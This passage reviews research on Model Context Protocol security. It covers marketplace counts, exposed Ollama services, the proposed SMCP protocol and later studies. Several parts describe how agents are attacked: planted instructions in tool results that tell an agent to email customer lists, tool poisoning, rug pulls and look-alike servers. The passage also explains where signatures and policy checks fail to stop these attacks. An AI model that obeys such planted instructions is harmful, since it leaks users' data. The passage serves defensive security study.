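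Not every listing is a working MCP server. The group checked a sample of 300 and found that 30 concerned something other than MCP and another 18 were unfinished or unavailable, which left 252, or 84%. Adding up the collections would not give a reliable total, because a developer can list the same server in several places. The figures also don't measure how many people use the servers, and most of the GPTs that the group had counted earlier went almost unused.

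Hou and colleagues also use market data to argue that more and more people are using unofficial installers, which often supply old versions of servers without the latest security fixes. Some users turn to these programs because setting up a server by hand is awkward. Between March and September, the number of GitHub users who had starred one of them, mcp-installer, rose from 767 to 1,432. Another, mcp-get, also gained stars while its list of servers stayed at 59.

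The data don't establish this claim. Stars measure interest rather than installations, and the length of a list doesn't show how old its programs are. Some of the lists also grew, mcp.run from 118 servers to 242 and Smithery from 2,942 to 7,437. Testing the claim would require comparing the versions that the installers supply with the latest releases.

### Who should oversee the servers

The paper first criticizes MCP for lacking central oversight. Independent developers publish the servers, and nobody audits them or makes sure security fixes reach users. The paper therefore calls for an official registry, where people could find and verify servers, and an official package system with a standard format and version control.

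This is somewhat at odds with the March paper, which called for identity checks without a central authority. The two positions are compatible if the protocol stays open to everyone and the registry only certifies servers. But the group's work on app stores is a reason not to expect too much from a registry, since OpenAI and FlowGPT had full control of their stores and still let in the group's malicious test apps. Verifying a developer's identity would help against look-alike names, but somebody would still have to read the descriptions and examine each update.

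MCP's maintainers opened a preview of an official registry in September 2025. It lists servers and points to packages stored elsewhere, so it meets the first of the two requests better than the second.

Much of the remaining advice applies good security practice to each phase of a server's life. During creation, developers should generate a server's name, version and code fingerprint automatically, so that others can spot altered copies. At deployment, they should give the server only the access it needs. A server that only reads a database, for example, should have an account that cannot change or delete records. In operation, the host should check each command against the server's declared abilities and end idle sessions. In maintenance, a second person should approve changes to the settings, and the server should return to its last stable version if an update fails. These measures would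 limit the damage even when the model fails to stop an attack, which makes them more dependable than filters for suspicious wording. The paper doesn't test them or estimate how much time or money they would require from the volunteers who write many of the servers.

Hou and colleagues observe that large platforms are reluctant to open their data, which is another obstacle, though not a security one. A shared protocol is of limited use to an agent if the owners of the services it needs will not connect them.

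From March 2025, the MCP specification included an optional authorisation method for servers reached over the web, based on OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. The October text therefore overstated the gap when it said that MCP had no standard framework for establishing who is connecting and what they may do. But the practical weakness it described was real. If a host leaves a local server open without authentication, another program on the same computer, even a browser extension, can send it commands as if it were the user. The paper recommends authentication on every connection and short-lived credentials that stop working as soon as they are revoked. It also suggests additions to the protocol, such as an expiry time for sessions. In February 2026, Hou and six co-authors proposed their own security extension.

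## A proposed secure protocol and the response of other researchers, 2025–2026

For the MCP study, Hou's group attacked servers it had built itself. In May 2025, between the first version of that study and its rewriting, the group also measured software that other people were running. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) counted LLM services that anyone could reach over the internet and tested samples of them for open access. Hou and Jiahao Han contributed equally. The study doesn't cover MCP servers, but it deals with a similar problem, in which people install a convenient tool and leave it unprotected.

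### Finding exposed LLM services

Many people run language models on their own machines with free programs such as Ollama, which loads a model and answers requests from other software. If a machine's owner opens the program to the internet without a password, strangers can use the model and may tie up the hardware.

The researchers looked for such services with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services. They searched for signs of 15 programs, such as a default port number, a page title or the greeting "Ollama is running", and checked some of the results by hand. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, nearly half of them running Ollama. The total included 111,728 services in the United States and 56,593 in China.

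This total probably overstates the number of LLM services. It includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks and 4,526 pages built with FastAPI, both of which are general programming tools. The researchers identified the chat program Jan by searching for "Jan" in page titles on port 3000, which could match unrelated pages. The domain nellasushi.es accounted for 6,206 services on two internet addresses. The researchers attribute such clusters to hosting companies or scripts that reuse the same template. They don't consider whether some could be decoy machines, which imitate vulnerable software to attract attackers.

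To see what strangers could do, the researchers took 158 API endpoints from the programs' documentation. An endpoint is an address for one function, such as listing the available models. They sent requests without a login to a sample of services for each of 13 programs, leaving out two whose endpoints were not standard. The table gives the results for six of the programs. Its last column is each response rate multiplied by the number of services found.

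| Program | Services found | Sampled | Responded without a login | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 (80%) | about 125,000 |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 2 (0.5%) | about 200 |
| Jan | 28,445 | 380 | 5 (1.3%) | about 400 |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 53 (14%) | about 3,400 |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 42 (11%) | about 1,700 |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 370 | 60 (16%) | about 1,600 |

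Across all 13 programs, the same calculation gives about 133,000 open services, of which Ollama makes up 94%. For the other 12 programs, only about one in 20 services responded. Hou and colleagues describe a systemic weakness across the field, but the open services they found were mainly Ollama, and requiring a password in that program alone would cover most of them.

Some of the responses are also hard to interpret. About 75% of the sampled Ollama services responded to a request to list their models, 57% to one to generate text and 28% to one to delete a model. The authors say they sent only harmless, read-only requests, but they don't explain how they tested deletion under that rule. The 28% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many models a stranger could have erased. The result for listing models is easier to trust because that request only reads information. Only nine of the 384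 services gave their version number, which is odd, since few owners would hide the version but leave the model open.

The study also found that about 130,000 services, or 40%, used unencrypted connections, so someone on the same network could read the prompts and answers. Of 375 sampled services running ComfyUI, a program for generating images, 17 revealed details of their operating system and graphics card, and 12 let strangers submit tasks. Hou and colleagues recommend that such programs accept only local connections by default and require a login for sensitive functions.

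### One tool call through SMCP

After listing security threats to MCP, the group proposed changes to the protocol in *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Hou and Shenao Wang were joint first authors, and all seven authors worked at HUST. The Secure Model Context Protocol (SMCP) keeps MCP's basic way of finding and calling tools but adds identity management, mutual authentication, a security context for each call, policy enforcement and audit logging. In the paper's main example, a data analyst asks a reporting agent for North American sales figures for the third quarter of 2025.

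First, the analyst, the agent and the sales tool all need an entry in a Trusted Component Registry. A developer who registers an agent submits digital fingerprints of its code and a description of its functions. A registration service checks both and assigns the agent a 32-character identity code, and a separate service issues a certificate that ties the identity code to a cryptographic key. The registry also enforces naming rules and keeps a version history to defend against look-alike servers, fake installers and rug pulls.

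People would have to examine each entry and update, as with the registry that the MCP study had called for, and the paper doesn't say who would do or pay for that work. A server on its developer's own computer could also start giving different answers without the developer reporting the change. In March 2025 Hou had favoured identity checks without a central authority, but the SMCP example relies on a "centralized registry".

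Next, the agent and the sales tool prove their identities to each other. Each signs a fresh challenge with its private key, and the other checks the signature and confirms that the certificate has not been revoked. An impostor without the key would fail, as would a replay of an old exchange. Someone who had stolen a valid key would still get through until its owner noticed and had the certificate revoked.

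The agent then attaches a security context to its request. In the example, the context records that the analyst delegated the task to the agent, rates the risk as medium and labels the data as internal. The tool can therefore identify who the agent is acting for, even if several agents have passed the task along. The paper gives no method for determining the risk level, although some of its policies depend on it.

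A policy engine compares the context with the tool's rules and permits the call, with or without conditions, or refuses it. The sales tool accepts only data analysts and sales analysts from one company, acting through an approved agent. The engine allows this request provided the tool returns aggregated figures and removes personal data. It also sets limits of 5,000 rows and five seconds. Policy enforcement looks like the most useful of the five parts against prompt injection, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. If an agent has permission only to read sales totals, an attacker can't use it to delete the database.

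Finally, the tool signs its response, and the system records the identities, the decision and a summary of the result in an audit log. In the example, the company must keep these records for at least a year. They would help investigators find out who authorised a harmful action, but only after it had happened. The sample log entry repeats the monthly revenue, so the company would have to protect the log as carefully as the sales data.

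### What an authenticated server could still do

If the sales tool's owner were malicious, or someone had planted text in its database, the tool could return the correct figures together with an instruction to email a customer list to an outside address. The response's signature would be valid, because a signature only proves who sent the text and that nobody altered it on the way. The policy engine would block the email if the agent had no permission to send it. But if the analyst often emails customer data, the request would come from a genuine agent acting for a genuine user, and might well pass.

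The MCP study's demonstration of indirect prompt injection raises the same difficulty. The user was entitled to open the private GitHub project, so checking the user's rights would not have stopped the model from opening it. A policy that limited the agent to the public project would have stopped it, but somebody would need to write such a narrow policy for each task.

SMCP does include one safeguard against the lasting effects of planted text. A tool's settings can forbid agents from storing its results in long-term memory, as the sales tool's settings do. This would stop planted instructions from carrying over into later sessions, as long as the agent follows the rule.

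The authors match 26 risks with parts of SMCP and mark none of them as unsolved. They write that policy checks ensure that prompts cannot "escalate privileges or induce undesired behaviors". Good policies could plausibly prevent privilege escalation, but the claim about undesired behaviors is too strong, since an agent can do harm with the permissions it already has. To counter persuasive tool descriptions, they check that each description is signed and authentic. As with rug pulls, this fails when the signer is the attacker.

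Hou and colleagues say they demonstrate SMCP's effectiveness, but the paper only illustrates the design by describing a workflow and giving sample messages. They did not attack a working version or measure how much the extra checks would slow an agent down. They plan to produce reference implementations and integrate SMCP into existing MCP software in the near term. The sample messages identify the agent as "AGENT-REPORT-ENTRY-0001", although the design calls for a 32-character code.

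The authors also overstate the gap they want to fill when they write that MCP had no dedicated protocol-level security enhancement. The official specification already had its optional OAuth method, and their own literature review describes MCIP, which uses a second model and tracking tools to control where information flows.

OAuth lets a user approve a client's access to a server reached over the web. SMCP would go much further by requiring everyone to register, checking every call and covering tools on the user's own computer. Companies would get finer control, but developers and policy writers would have more work. The paper doesn't mention OAuth, so it gives no reason why MCP's maintainers should adopt a new system instead of extending the one they have.

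Many developers had not adopted even the simpler method. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), Zhou and colleagues scanned 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet and found that most lacked OAuth credentials. SMCP would probably spread only if the companies behind the main AI applications required it. (It is unrelated to SecMCP, an earlier defence by Shi and colleagues that looks for signs that an attacker has steered a conversation off course.)

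### How others used and tested the MCP study

Later papers cite the MCP study mainly as a guide to the threats. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security census of servers that change without notice, credits it with mapping a server's lifecycle and listing 16 threats. *Exposed by Design* (August 2026) is more critical and says that the study has "no empirical measurements of deployed systems". This criticism is fair with regard to security, since the group attacked only its own servers. The group had published a method for finding exposed services in May 2025 and could have searched for MCP servers in the same way.

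In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers, mostly for security flaws and code that is hard to maintain. They found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and signs of poor code design in 66%. They also found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%, or about 100 servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). This suggests that tool poisoning also occurred outside the laboratory, but an automated scan cannot show that a developer meant harm or that a model would have followed the hidden text.

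In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected listings from six marketplaces and found that more than half of the listed projects were invalid or of low value. In the sample from the MCP study by Hou's group, only 16% were irrelevant, unfinished or unavailable. The two figures measure different things, since a working server can still be of little value, but both suggest that marketplace totals are inflated.

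Li and Gao studied naming attacks, among other problems, in 67,057 entries from six registries. *Same Name, Different Server* reports that they identified 833 vulnerable servers. That is about 1.2% of the entries, far below the 7.2% that Hasan and colleagues found. The two teams looked for different faults, and one server can have entries in several registries, so the lower figure doesn't show that servers had become safer.

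The October 2025 text of the MCP study left success rates and comparisons between models to future work, but other researchers had already started on this. In August 2025 a different Guo, Yongjian Guo, and colleagues published *Systematic Analysis of MCP Security*, which introduced a collection of attacks called MCPLib and measured how well they worked. In the same month, other researchers released MCPTox, which tests tool poisoning on real servers, and MCPSecBench, which covers 17 types of attack. Such tests can help show which threats are most urgent, although this may change with each new generation of models.

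Weibo Zhao and colleagues then studied servers whose developers are the attackers. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) sorts the attacks into 12 categories by the part of the server that carries them, and reports tests of working examples against real AI applications and models. Malicious servers were easy to build and hard to detect. Zhao's experiments are better evidence of whether the applications people use would stop such attacks, because Hou's group had used its own host program for its demonstrations.

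In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) objects more broadly that most existing threat lists sort attacks by type, which doesn't tell a designer where to put a defence, and treat attacks as single events, even though planted text may take effect weeks later. The objection applies only partly to the MCP study, which records the stage at which each threat enters and notes that a developer can plant a poisoned description long before anyone uses the tool. Chu also argues that a defence in one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. If so, SMCP's identity checks would need to be combined with defences that examine what the model reads.

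### Publication and Hou's latest work

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the study by Hou and colleagues, was first an unreviewed preprint and has since been published in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*. FSE 2026 also included it in its track for papers that a journal had already accepted. The change is easy to miss because DBLP still listed only the preprint at the end of January 2026. In April, Chu counted seven peer-reviewed papers on MCP security and said who wrote six of them, but did not name Hou.

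Nor was the study a security analysis of hundreds of servers, since the group did not test its 300 sampled listings for vulnerabilities.

Hou's other recent work is closer to ordinary software engineering. DBLP lists a 2025 benchmark for analysing software licences, a tool that generates user interface code from designs, and *Software Engineering for Large Language Models*, a review with Hongzhou Rao as first author. The review covers the use of software engineering methods to build and maintain LLMs, a subject that Hou's 2023 survey had excluded.

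Hou's homepage lists awards only up to 2023, including a China National Scholarship in 2022 and a prize for their undergraduate thesis. In 2026, the SMCP paper and the FSE programme still listed Hou's affiliation as HUST.
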